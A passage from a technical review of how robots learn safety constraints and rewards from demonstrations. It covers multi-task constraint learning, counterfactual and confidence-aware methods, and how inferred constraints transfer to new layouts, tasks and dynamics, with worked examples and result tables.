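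A poor nominal reward causes similar trouble even if the demonstrator is careful. The same 2026 paper tested this on a larger problem, in which neural networks learned the constraints of five simulated robots from many recordings. When the researchers replaced the exact reward with a neural approximation, constraint violations rose on all five. For the ant with a limit on its joint speeds, they rose from 15 to 89 steps per 1,000. Training the approximation to match the slope of the reward as well as its value reduced violations on every robot, though only to 67 for that ant.

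### Several tasks under the same rule

A second task can force the demonstrator to change a feature that stayed constant in the first. If the woman later crosses the dance floor to fetch a chair, the learner can rule out a permanent ban on crossing the floor. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) presents a method based on this idea. The method needs the reward for each task and assumes that all tasks share the same dynamics and constraint.

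Like the single-task version described earlier, the method alternates between choosing a cost and retraining, but it trains one policy per task and learns one constraint for all of them. It chooses the cost by comparing the learner with the demonstrators across all the tasks, and considers only costs that keep every demonstrator within the limit. So it rejects a false wall that fits one task's recordings if a demonstrator walks through it in another task.

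Kim and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could pass through the walls, but each step inside a wall counted as a violation. Ten tasks led from the left side of the maze to different cells on the right. The method learned walls that did not exist when it was given only one task, and these would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. It recovered the maze approximately when it learned from all ten.

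Neither averaging ten separately learned constraints nor taking their maximum gave a sensible maze. This would be expected if each network marks as forbidden most of the cells its own demonstrator didn't visit, since most tasks leave most cells unvisited. With joint training, a visit in any one task is evidence that the cell isn't a wall.

In a simpler experiment, the same robot had to respect either a speed limit or a straight boundary, and one task was enough for the method to find the true limit in each case. Kim and colleagues had restricted the candidates to linear functions of speed or position. When they added random noise to the demonstrator's actions, the method no longer found the exact limit. The policy it learned still earned more reward than the noisy demonstrator's and was just as safe, so a learner can sometimes act well without identifying the rule.

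Kim and colleagues give a theoretical guarantee of finding the exact constraint, but it requires as many distinct optimal policies as there are state-action pairs, each at the limit of what the constraint allows. For a grid with 100 squares and four actions, that means 400 policies.

They also prove a more practical result for a learner that only has to do well on average over tasks from the same source. The number of training tasks it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints and with the inverse square of the allowed error. Going from a thousand candidates to a million roughly doubles the number of tasks, and halving the allowed error quadruples it.

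Assuming that tasks share a constraint doesn't suit rules that apply only in some situations. In the paint example, if one task involves carrying an open tin and another doesn't, the second demonstrator may cross the rug, which would remove the rug from the list of constraints unless the state records whether the robot is carrying paint.

### Inventing the evidence

A learner can generate alternatives to the recording instead of using more tasks. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* does this with a method called CF-KKT. The method learns a model of the dynamics from safe demonstrations, then randomly changes the actions in stretches of 24 recorded steps. It uses the model to predict where each altered sequence would lead.

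CF-KKT compares the predicted reward of alternative actions with that of the original actions, including an estimate of the reward the robot could get afterwards. As in Chou and colleagues' 2018 method, any alternative that scores higher must break a constraint if the demonstrator was optimal and the predictions are right. CF-KKT therefore trains a neural network to give such alternatives a high cost. On the demonstrated steps, a second part of the training keeps the cost low and encourages the network to satisfy a simplified version of the KKT conditions.

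The researchers tested this way of selecting alternatives on the five simulated robots. For each robot, at least 92 per cent of the selected alternatives violated a true constraint. Looking several steps ahead mattered for constraints that take time to break. On the half-cheetah, none of the selected alternatives violated the position limit on the first step, but 83 per cent were violating it by the last step.

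The two parts of the training produce opposite errors when used alone. The table shows the percentage of moves each version permits in a separate set of recordings, some of which break the constraint.

| Robot | True constraint | Alternatives only | Optimality only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 77 | 0 | 99 | 68 |
| Ant, joint limit | 63 | 0 | 89 | 53 |
| Hopper | 45 | 0 | 59 | 24 |
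| Half-cheetah | 51 | 0 | 39 | 36 |
| Walker | 26 | 0 | 69 | 20 |

Training on the alternatives alone made the network forbid everything, which is the degenerate constraint described earlier. The optimality conditions alone usually produced a constraint that was too permissive, because they provide little information about places the demonstrator never went. Using both produced a constraint much closer to the true one, though still stricter for every robot.

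CF-KKT also produced 35 to 97 per cent fewer violations than ICSDICE, an earlier method that learns from both safe and unsafe recordings. In four two-dimensional mazes, the overlap between the learned and true unsafe regions, divided by their combined area, averaged 0.71 for CF-KKT and 0.43 for ICSDICE.

These tests show that a learner can learn constraints without unsafe recordings, but they don't show that a few safe recordings are enough. CF-KKT had about 50 recordings for each robot and about 30,000 recorded steps for each maze. The robots' final policies were also trained on data that included violations, although the constraint network wasn't. With a single recording, the dynamics model would have to predict the effects of actions that hardly appear in its training data.

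### Checking whether there is enough data

A learner can also report that it needs more demonstrations. In *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the user chooses a confidence level, such as 90 per cent, and the method looks for a constraint that has that probability of being at least as strict as the true one.

Like the variational method described earlier, it represents its uncertainty with a beta distribution. This distribution is over the share of people who would judge a trajectory safe. The method uses a value low enough that the true share exceeds it with the chosen probability, rather than the mean.

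Suppose the learner starts with every share equally likely and counts each similar demonstration as one observation of "safe". (In the actual method, a neural network sets how much each demonstration counts.) After one demonstration the mean is 0.67, but the lower bound at 90 per cent confidence is only 0.32. After ten, the figures are 0.92 and 0.81. The learner therefore forbids a great deal when it has little data, and forbids less as the evidence grows.

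This gives a way to test whether there is enough data. The user sets a target reward, and the method trains a policy under the cautious constraint. If the policy falls short of the target, the user collects more demonstrations or accepts less confidence. The test can mislead if the true constraint makes the target impossible, because more demonstrations won't help.

Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues tested 100, 200 and 300 demonstrations on a simulated walker at a confidence level of 80 per cent. In all three cases, the final policy broke the true constraint in fewer than 20 per cent of runs, and its reward rose with the number of demonstrations. In another experiment, with 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence level from 30 to 90 per cent reduced violations and reward.

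Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues treat a violation rate below 20 per cent as support for 80 per cent confidence, but the two quantities differ. A constraint can be too loose in places the policy rarely visits, so a low violation rate doesn't prove that the constraint was strict enough. The researchers also assume a known reward and optimal demonstrators, so the stated confidence doesn't account for the possibility that the demonstrator was careless.

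### Asking the demonstrator

If the demonstrator is still available, the learner can get the missing information from them. In *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Ohn-Bar and colleagues, 2018), a person gives one or two full demonstrations and names the subgoals that every successful route must pass through. The agent then attempts each part of the task. If it takes too many steps to reach a subgoal, the person demonstrates only that part. The agent learns from these partial demonstrations and from its own failures.

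The experiments used three grids and a car-parking task with about 5,000 states. With this method, the agent needed fewer demonstrated steps to perform well than it did with ordinary maximum-entropy IRL or with full demonstrations after each failure. Random subgoals worked on a 12-by-12 grid but not on a 16-by-16 one, so the choice of subgoals mattered. People chose the subgoals, but a shortest-path planner produced the demonstrations, so the experiments don't show how well the method works when people make mistakes in their demonstrations.

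The method learns a reward rather than a constraint. If a person labels the mouth of the pipe as a subgoal, the method can identify where the approach ends, but not whether alignment is required afterwards. A partial demonstration on a tilted pipe would help more, because fewer features would stay constant by accident in both recordings. Suppose six features stayed constant by accident in the first recording. If each had a 0.3 probability of staying constant in an independent second recording, an average of only 1.8 would do so.

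The learner could also ask whether each of the six has to stay constant. The answer can distinguish a constraint from a strong preference, which another demonstration can do only if it happens to offer the demonstrator enough reason to give up the preference.

### Candidates from language models

Language models are another source of prior knowledge. A model trained on large amounts of text may well associate an open tin of paint with a ruined rug, even though nothing in the recording connects them. Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, can apply such knowledge to a video.

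*Actions as Language* (2025) uses Google's Gemini to divide each robot recording into steps and describe them. The descriptions then serve as training data for another model that controls a robot. At run time, a verifier determines whether the robot retries the current subtask or moves on to the next.

*Annotation-Free One-Shot Imitation Learning for Multi-Step Manipulation Tasks* (2025) also does not need a person to mark the segments. It splits one demonstration into ordered subtasks and picks a key moment in each. The robot aligns itself with the scene at that moment and replays the rest of the recorded motion. This suits tasks whose parts keep their shape, but a motion recorded with a straight pipe would take the clamp out of a bent one.

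Proposing candidate constraints requires facts as well as segments. *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025) prompts a vision-language model to list yes-or-no facts that might matter in a set of demonstrations, such as whether a burger is cooked. The list should also include important facts that don't change, since these might turn out to be constraints. The system later selects a subset of the list, and it fails if the original list lacks a fact that the task needs. The paper therefore also has the model add synonyms and antonyms to make the list longer.

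A longer list of candidate constraints is less likely to omit the real rule, but the demonstration will satisfy more of them by chance. With 60 independent candidates and the same probability of 0.3, one demonstration would yield 18 false constraints on average. Synonyms aren't independent, so they would add fewer false constraints, but the learner would still need more demonstrations or a good prior to choose among the candidates.

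The language model's suggestions can also be wrong. Rickenbach, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *DEMONSTRATE* that when a language model writes a robot's control problem, there is often no principled way to check for invented content before the robot moves. Their method uses the language model only to represent task descriptions as numbers, learns the control problem from a few demonstrations of related tasks, and can assess such errors before the robot moves.

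*CEDAR* (Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi, 2026) keeps the language model's judgements but turns them into finite automata, which a program can check. The system uses records of the agent's actions and their results to help correct the automata. It can then combine a skill with a rule such as "sleep at night" into a controller that can't break the rule as learned. In Minecraft, it maintained constraints on time and place that a system using model-written programs failed to keep. But CEDAR starts from instructions, so the user has already said that sleeping at night is a rule and not a habit.

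## How well inferred constraints transfer to new environments

A robot can infer a constraint correctly and still misapply it when its surroundings change. According to Yue and colleagues, most constraint-learning studies apply the inferred constraint only in the environment where they inferred it. In an early exception, *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Malik and colleagues asked whether a constraint would also work for agents with different bodies or rewards.

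### Three kinds of change

A new layout puts the walls, pipes or obstacles in different places. A new task gives the robot a different goal. New dynamics change the results of its actions, as when a car drives off a dry road onto ice.

A constraint transfers to a new layout only if it refers to objects that the robot can find there. For example, a demonstrator might follow a wall that runs along the line y = 0, staying between 10 and 15 cm away. A learner that records coordinates infers that y must be between 10 and 15 cm, while a learner that records distance from the wall infers the same limits for that distance. The two rules permit the same positions on that side of the wall. If the wall in the next room runs along y = 30 cm, however, the coordinate rule puts the robot on the other side of the wall, while the distance rule keeps it between y = 40 and y = 45 cm.

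CBN-IRL's constraints carried over to bent pipes because they limited the clamp's angle and distance relative to the pipe. But a single recording may not show which object a constraint depends on. If a table stood 1 metre from the wall, the demonstrator also stayed 85 to 90 cm from the table, so a rule about the table would fit just as well. A second recording with the table moved would distinguish the two rules.

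To transfer to a new task, an inferred constraint must not depend on the old goal. If every demonstration ends in the kitchen, a learner can wrongly infer that places off the route to the kitchen are forbidden, which would block a robot's route to the bathroom. The constraint must also apply to the new task, which no learning method can guarantee. For example, a robot fetching a closed tin of paint doesn't need to follow a learned rule to avoid the rug.

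To transfer to new dynamics, a constraint has to describe the failure itself, such as a collision, rather than the precautions that the demonstrator's machine required. For example, the distance at which a driver starts to brake depends on the brakes and the road, as well as on the rule against hitting things.

### Removing the old task from the constraint

*Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* presents a method, transferable constraint learning (TCL), that tries to separate the constraint from the task. It first uses ordinary maximum causal entropy IRL to infer a single reward r from the demonstrations. It then splits this reward into two parts,

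r = r_p + r_c,

where r_p is the task reward and r_c is the residual. The learned cost is −r_c.

Infinitely many pairs of reward terms add up to r, so TCL restricts r_p to functions of a few features that the user chooses, such as distance from the goal. Among these functions, it searches for the one whose policy is closest to the policy for the full reward. The part of r that these features can't explain becomes the constraint.

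For example, IRL might infer a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and −4 for each step too close to a wall. If r_p can depend only on distance from the goal, it can account for the 10 but not the −4, so TCL assigns a penalty of 4 to each step near the wall. When the goal moves, the robot discards the reward of 10 and keeps the penalty. If part of the 10 had stayed in r_c, the robot would still be rewarded for reaching the old goal while it pursued the new one.

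How well the task reward can be separated from the constraint penalty depends on the choice of task features. If moving towards the goal always meant moving away from the wall, a reward for being near the goal could absorb some of the penalty for being near the wall.

In a new environment, the user supplies a new task reward, and the robot trains a new policy while keeping the learned cost within a limit. TCL sets this limit to the highest cost of any demonstrated step, so that it permits everything the demonstrator did, but one careless step can loosen the limit for the whole task. For example, if one step has a cost of 0.9 and the others have costs of 0.1 or 0.2, the limit is 0.9.

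The researchers compared TCL with five other methods on three simulated tasks, using 32 demonstrations for each. In one task, a tray had to carry an object to a goal without the object tilting more than 15 degrees. The demonstrations used a bar, and the 6,000 test environments used three types of object. Half of the tests had starts and goals similar to the demonstrated ones, and half had random ones. A new object balances differently, so these tests changed the dynamics as well as the task.

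TCL succeeded in up to 89.1 per cent of the tray runs. According to the paper, its success rate with new objects was up to 72 per cent higher than the next-best method's. Three of the other methods, including the constraint learner from CBN-IRL, did about equally well with familiar starts and goals, but their success rates fell sharply with new objects. The constraint learner, which keeps each feature within its demonstrated range, was the only component of CBN-IRL tested, so the results don't cover that method's segments or subgoals.

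In the other two tasks, the layout changed. In one, a point had to stay between 0.10 and 0.15 units from a curved wall, and in the other, a bar had to keep pressing hard enough on a curved surface. The researchers generated 100 random curves for each task. TCL had the lowest violation rate on both. Two of the other methods often reached the goal, but mostly by violating the constraint.

To test how well TCL separates the constraint from the task reward, the researchers used 100 randomly generated reaching tasks in which they knew the true task reward and constraint. TCL's inferred constraint had almost no correlation with the task reward, while the other methods' constraints correlated strongly with it. This supports the explanation that the other methods' constraints failed because they still contained parts of the old task.

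TCL also ran on a real robot arm, which learned from 16 demonstrations with a bar on its tray and then carried a T-shaped object. The paper gives no success rate for this test.

### Limiting the robot to mixtures of safe behaviour

TCL requires the user to specify which features the task reward may use. Lindner and colleagues' method, Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), needs no information about the demonstrators' rewards. It assumes that every demonstrator stayed within the limits and that each cost is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. A policy's expected cost then depends only on its expected feature totals.

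Suppose delivery driver A averages no tolls and 20 minutes on residential streets per trip, while driver B averages £8 in tolls and no time on residential streets. A van that follows A's policy on half its trips and B's on the other half averages £4 and 10 minutes. However tolls and residential minutes are weighted, the van's expected cost is the average of A's and B's, so if both drivers are within a limit on that cost, the van is too.

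The same reasoning applies to any weighted average of demonstrators. The set of all these averages is called the convex hull. If a third driver, C, pays no tolls and avoids residential streets, the hull is a triangle with A, B and C at its corners. Lindner and colleagues prove that every policy whose feature totals lie in the hull is safe, even if the demonstrators did their own tasks badly. The edges of the hull translate into constraints, so a standard constrained planner can look for the best policy under a new reward.

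A van that averages £8 in tolls and 20 minutes on residential streets lies outside the triangle. It would be safe if the firm had separate limits on tolls and minutes, but unsafe if the firm had a single limit on a combination of the two. The three drivers' behaviour fits both possibilities, so CoCoRL excludes the policy. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set of policies can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions.

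With only one demonstration, the hull is a single point, so the robot may choose only policies with exactly the same expected feature totals as the demonstrator's. If B is the only demonstrator, CoCoRL doesn't assume that spending less is safer, so it rules out a policy that spends £3 on tolls. For some features, such as distance from other cars, less would be more dangerous. Kim and colleagues warn that a learner that can only replay an expert's past behaviour may do extremely badly on a new task.

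A single recording also gives only a rough estimate of the demonstrator's expected totals. In CoCoRL's guarantee for estimated totals, halving the allowed error quadruples the number of recordings needed from each demonstrator.

More demonstrators make the hull larger. Lindner and colleagues prove that the hull eventually contains the best safe policy if the demonstrators are optimal, or nearly so, for rewards drawn from the same distribution as the robot's later tasks. The proof assumes that rewards are also weighted sums of the features. Reaching that point may take many demonstrations, because they have to reveal the corners of the true safe set. With ten limits and six features, there can be on the order of 1,000 corners.

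### CoCoRL under new goals and new dynamics

CoCoRL's guarantee can still hold when the dynamics change because the method restricts feature totals instead of actions. If a toll road closes, following driver B's old instructions may send the van through residential streets. CoCoRL looks for a policy whose feature totals under the new conditions still lie in the hull, although there may not be one.

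Lindner and colleagues tested transfer on 10-by-10 grids with 20 goals and 10 cells that had a limit on how often the agent could visit them. They ran three experiments, each with 100 random seeds. The first kept everything the same, the second changed the goals, and the third changed the dynamics by removing a 20 per cent chance that the agent would move at random.

The experiments compared CoCoRL with three ways of using IRL. One inferred a reward from each demonstration and added the average of these rewards to the new reward. The other two inferred a penalty shared by all the demonstrations, and one of these also received the demonstrators' true rewards. None of the three learned safe policies in any experiment. This agrees with the earlier result that a shared penalty may not exist even when the rewards are known.

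Another baseline stored the demonstrators' policies and chose the best one for the new reward. It matched CoCoRL exactly in the first two experiments but became unsafe when the dynamics changed. CoCoRL stayed safe in all three, and its reward approached that of the best safe policy as the number of demonstrations grew.

The second set of tests used a simulated four-way junction, with constraints on variables such as speed and distance from other cars. Lindner and colleagues tested transfer to a new task by learning constraints from cars that turned left or right and applying them to a car going straight. They tested transfer to a new environment by learning constraints in traffic with very defensive drivers and applying them in traffic with very aggressive ones.

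CoCoRL was safe in both tests and earned high rewards with about 200 demonstrations. The IRL policies usually avoided crashes, since crashes also lowered their reward, but they ignored limits that conflicted with the reward, such as the speed limit. They broke the constraints much more often under a new reward, probably because the penalty was no longer the right size.

CoCoRL was safe in the driving tests partly because the car stopped before the junction, and earned no reward, when the planner couldn't find a policy inside the hull. The planner's random search sometimes failed to find one when the hull was small, and a learner with one demonstration would have the smallest hull.

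### Corrected rewards and explicit constraints

The penalties that failed in these tests are reward corrections. Yue and colleagues found that such corrections take less data to infer than explicit costs but are less reliable in a new environment. Their upper bounds on the number of samples for the two approaches differ by a factor that grows as 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. This expression equals 100 when γ is 0.9 and 10,000 when γ is 0.99, but the actual gap could be smaller because these are only upper bounds. The analysis also assumes the learner can sample the dynamics and the expert's choices in any state, which a recording doesn't allow.

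The learner uses the extra data to judge actions that the expert never took. As in Chou and colleagues' method, the constraint must forbid any of these actions that would have earned more reward than the expert's choice, but it need not forbid the rest. The learner therefore has to estimate the reward of each untried action. This step isn't necessary for learning a reward correction.

In the new environment, a larger reward or different dynamics can cancel out the correction, just as a shortcut that saves more distance can outweigh a fixed penalty for leaving the pipe. Yue and colleagues prove that an explicit cost keeps the robot safe in the critical regions that the two environments share. They also give a condition on how similar the environments must be for the new policy to be close to optimal.

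The need for shared regions limits transfer. In the courtyard example, the demonstration gave almost no evidence about the gate on the long way round. If the robot's new goal is on that side of the building, the inferred constraint may not cover the area where the robot needs it.

### Learning where failure becomes inevitable

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, identify a different problem with new dynamics. They distinguish between the failure set, which contains the states where the robot has already failed, and the backward reachable tube, which contains every state from which no way of controlling the robot can prevent failure under the worst possible disturbances, such as gusts of wind. A car speeding towards a tree is already in the tube when it is 5 metres away. Qadri and colleagues argue that constraint learning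 recovers the tube, even when the demonstrator was thinking only about the failure set.

A car that can brake but not steer needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop from speed v at braking rate b. At 10 m/s, that is 10 metres on a dry road where the car brakes at 5 m/s², and 25 metres on ice where it brakes at 2 m/s². Safe drivers on the dry road will never be less than 10 metres from an obstacle at that speed, so their recordings fit the rule "don't be within 10 metres at 10 m/s" as well as they fit "don't hit the obstacle". If a car travelling at 10 m/s on ice starts braking only 10 metres away, it hits the obstacle at about 7.7 m/s.

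Qadri and colleagues prove a lemma that covers this ambiguity in general. It states that an expert who maximises an objective without ever entering the failure set has the same optimal policies as one who maximises the same objective, under the same dynamics, without ever entering the tube. This is because the tube includes the failure set, and any policy that enters the tube will eventually fail. Therefore, no number of safe demonstrations can show which of the two the expert was avoiding.

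Their main theorem shows that an idealised learner settles on the tube. The expert and the learner both maximise a known reward plus an entropy bonus. The learner can train policies perfectly, knows exactly how often the expert visits each state, and may use any function of the state as its constraint.

It starts with no constraint and trains a policy. The entropy bonus makes this policy visit every state with some probability. The expert, for the same reason, visits every state outside the tube, but never enters the tube itself. The learner then trains a classifier to tell its own states from the expert's. The best possible classifier gives state s the score

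c(s) = log(ρ_learner(s) / ρ_expert(s)),

where ρ is how often each of them visits s. If the learner spends 4 per cent of its time in a state and the expert spends 1 per cent, the score is log 4, or about 1.4. If the expert never goes there, the score is infinite. The states with infinite scores are exactly those in the tube, so the learner recovers it in a single round.

The proof relies on the expert visiting every safe state. A real expert leaves many safe states unvisited, and the formula would give those an infinite score too, so it would again forbid everything unseen. With one demonstration, that would be almost everything off the recorded path. Qadri and colleagues note that demonstrations of several tasks cover more of the safe states, and that the theorem still holds if the demonstrations together cover every safe state.

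They tested the prediction on a simulated car that had to avoid a circular obstacle with a radius of 1. An agile version could adjust its speed and turning rate by up to 1.5 units in either direction, and a less agile version by up to 0.7. For each version, they collected demonstrations of about 200 tasks with different starts and goals, and used Kim and colleagues' multi-task method to infer a constraint. They computed the true tubes separately with a numerical solver, on a grid of 8 million states.

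The less agile car had a larger tube and a larger inferred constraint. For both cars, the constraint matched the tube only approximately. Qadri and colleagues attribute the errors to parts of the state space that the demonstrations didn't cover, since training a policy for every task made it impractical to add many more demonstrations.

For the agile car, the tube was almost the same as the obstacle. Qadri and colleagues suggest that the problem had gone unnoticed because earlier studies mostly used agile systems. The tube for a slow-moving clamp is also hardly larger than the set of collisions, because the clamp can stop almost at once. The difference matters more for vehicles and other machines with momentum.

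### Using the constraint on another machine

Qadri and colleagues analysed what would happen if a robot treated another machine's constraint as a forbidden region, but they did not run a transfer experiment. They assumed that the robot optimises its policy under its own dynamics and that at least one policy avoids the region.

A constraint inferred from a machine that can stop or turn almost instantly is nearly the same as the failure set. The robot's planner then calculates how much extra room the robot needs, so the constraint transfers without problems.

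A constraint learned from a less agile machine makes a more agile robot too cautious. For example, a rule learned on ice forbids a car travelling at 10 m/s from being within 25 metres of an obstacle. On a dry road, the car would still keep 25 metres away, although 10 would be enough. In a narrow street, such a rule might leave no permitted route.

In the third case, a less agile machine uses a constraint learned from a moderately agile one, such as the dry-road rule on ice. Qadri and colleagues conclude that the robot would again be too cautious, but their assumptions seem to imply otherwise. The rule learned on the dry road forbids being closer than v²/10 metres at speed v. If a car on ice starts braking from 10 m/s at 20 metres, it is 1.25 metres away when it has slowed to 5 m/s, but the rule requires at least 2.5. To obey the rule all the way to a stop, the car has to start braking at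 25 metres, which is exactly the distance it needs to stop on ice.

The same argument works in general if the less agile robot's tube contains the other robot's, as Qadri and colleagues assume. If the less agile robot starts outside its own tube, it can stay outside it for good, and so also stay outside the smaller, learned region. The learned constraint therefore rules out nothing that the robot could have done safely.

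The dry-road distance is therefore dangerous only if the robot uses it as a fixed signal to start braking. A robot that plans ahead with an accurate model of the ice is safe, but one that has just driven onto ice may not have that model yet.

### Combining constraints from several machines

Qadri and colleagues propose a way to recover the failure set itself, but leave it for future work. They would collect demonstrations under varied dynamics, infer a constraint for each dynamics, and forbid only the states that every constraint forbids. Each tube contains the failure set, so their intersection does too, and it shrinks towards the failure set as more agile machines are included. With the two cars above and a third that brakes at 8 m/s², the constraints at 10 m/s forbid distances under 25, 10 and 6.25 metres, so their intersection forbids only distances under 6.25 metres.

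The combined constraint would need a planner even more than the original ones do, because 6.25 metres is a worse signal for braking on ice than 10 metres. Combining constraints would also make one kind of mistake rarer and another more common. If each of three constraints has an independent 30 per cent chance of forbidding a certain harmless state, their intersection forbids it only 2.7 per cent of the time. But if each has an independent 5 per cent chance of missing a dangerous state, the intersection misses it 14 per cent of the time, because a state is left out if any one of the three constraints misses it.

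They also suggest learning constraints from features that don't depend on the dynamics, as IRL researchers often do with rewards. For the car, distance from the obstacle would be such a feature. A learner that used distance but not speed couldn't express the rule about 10 metres at 10 m/s, so it would have less opportunity to confuse the tube with the obstacle.

If the dynamics stay the same, a tube does have an advantage over the failure set. It already excludes the states from which the robot can't recover, so the planner has fewer policies to search. Qadri and colleagues compare the tube to a value function, which makes planning easier than a reward does but is harder to transfer.

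### Choosing which dynamics to observe

Varied dynamics also help a learner infer rewards. In the earlier example of the robot with a worn joint, a shaped reward that fitted the original robot gave the wrong bonus on the worn one. Seeing the demonstrator use both robots would therefore remove an ambiguity that would remain after any number of recordings with the original robot alone.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the dynamics for each demonstration from a fixed list. This makes sense when the environment is easy to change but demonstrations are hard to collect. A robotics lab, for example, can easily change an object's weight but needs a skilled operator for every recording.

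The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For each set of dynamics, it calculates how much the demonstrator's behaviour would change if the weights changed slightly. A change of weights that has no effect on behaviour can't be detected under those dynamics. The learner tracks what it has found so far and chooses the dynamics that should most reduce the remaining uncertainty. This calculation needs a rough estimate of the reward, so the learner begins by trying each set of dynamics in turn.

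Villin and colleagues prove that, after this warm-up, the worst loss across the list falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many independent aspects of the reward the listed dynamics can reveal, not on the length of the list. For dynamics outside the list, aspects of the reward that nothing on the list reveals can add an error that further demonstrations can't reduce.

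One experiment tested the method on random problems with 20 states, five actions and a list of ten sets of dynamics. After 100 demonstrations, it measured the worst loss over 1,000 unseen sets of dynamics. In one version, the ten listed sets were about equally different from one another, while in the other some were nearly redundant and others were unusual.

| Method | Evenly varied list | Unevenly varied list |
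|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| Earlier method for choosing environments | 0.033 | 0.165 |
| Each set of dynamics in turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| IRL with one set of dynamics | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Behaviour cloning with one set of dynamics | 0.151 | 0.200 |

With an evenly varied list, most of the gain came from having several sets of dynamics, and how the learner chose among them hardly mattered. The choice mattered more when the list was uneven. In the last two rows, a reward learned from one set of dynamics did worse than copied actions, even with 100 demonstrations. This contradicts a common reason for preferring IRL to behaviour cloning, which is that rewards are expected to transfer better than copied actions. It also suggests caution about transferring a reward learned from a single demonstration.

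In a second experiment, the list contained 100 small mazes. Active choice without a warm-up reached the same loss after 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did after 100. It often chose unsolvable mazes. When walls cut off every goal but left the rest of the maze open, the demonstrator wandered at random, which showed that the reachable squares were all worth the same.

The method that Villin and colleagues tested transfers rewards rather than constraints, and they tested it only on small problems that they could solve exactly. A similar method could choose the vehicles and road surfaces for Qadri and colleagues' proposal, but it would need a way to measure how much each one reveals about the constraint.

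Transferring a reward to a new environment can introduce errors even if the reward was inferred well. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates errors due to the original demonstrations from those due to the new environment's transitions. Its method accounts for the new environment while inferring the reward, rather than afterward.

### New combinations of familiar parts

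A robot may face a goal and a set of dynamics that it has seen separately but never together. *ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) infers rewards for such new pairings. It trains one neural network to represent what expert states have in common under the same dynamics, and another to represent what they have in common under the same goal. It then rewards the robot for resembling the expert in both respects.

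The robot earned 93 to 97 per cent of the expert's reward on new pairings across four simulated bodies. Using a single network for both factors, instead of separating them, reduced the simulated ant's figure from 93 to 27 per cent.

But the method also received some expert states from the new pairing, equal to 20 per cent of one trajectory. Reducing this to 10 per cent lowered the half-cheetah robot's reward from 95 to 53 per cent of the expert's, and removing the states lowered it to 4 per cent. Gui and colleagues say that transfer without any such states is outside the scope of their work. The method also needs labels for the dynamics, the goal and the current phase of the task, which a segmentation method has to infer.

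### The transfer tests side by side

The table compares the tests in this section with the earlier tests of CBN-IRL and ILCL. Only CBN-IRL learned from a single demonstration, and its pipe tests changed the layout but not the dynamics.

| Method | Demonstrations | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBN-IRL | 1 | Shape of the pipe | 95 to 100 successes out of 100 on bent pipes |
| ILCL | 20 or 100 | Layout | Fewest violations, but still 63% of runs on the peg task |
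| TCL, tray | 32 | Object, start and goal | Up to 89.1% success |
| TCL, wall and wiping | 32 per task | Shape of the surface | Fewest violations of six methods |
| CoCoRL, grid | Varied | Goals, or randomness of moves | Safe in both tests |
| CoCoRL, driving | About 200 for high rewards | Route, or behaviour of other drivers | Safe in both tests, sometimes by stopping |
| Multi-task constraint learning, simulated car | About 200 | Nothing; transfer analysed in theory only | Constraint resembled the tube |
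| Active choice of dynamics (rewards only) | 100 | 1,000 unseen sets of dynamics | Worst loss of 0.126, against 0.244 for IRL with one set |
| ConTraIRL (rewards only) | Full source trajectories and 20% of one target trajectory | Pairing of dynamics and goal | 93 to 97% of the expert's reward |
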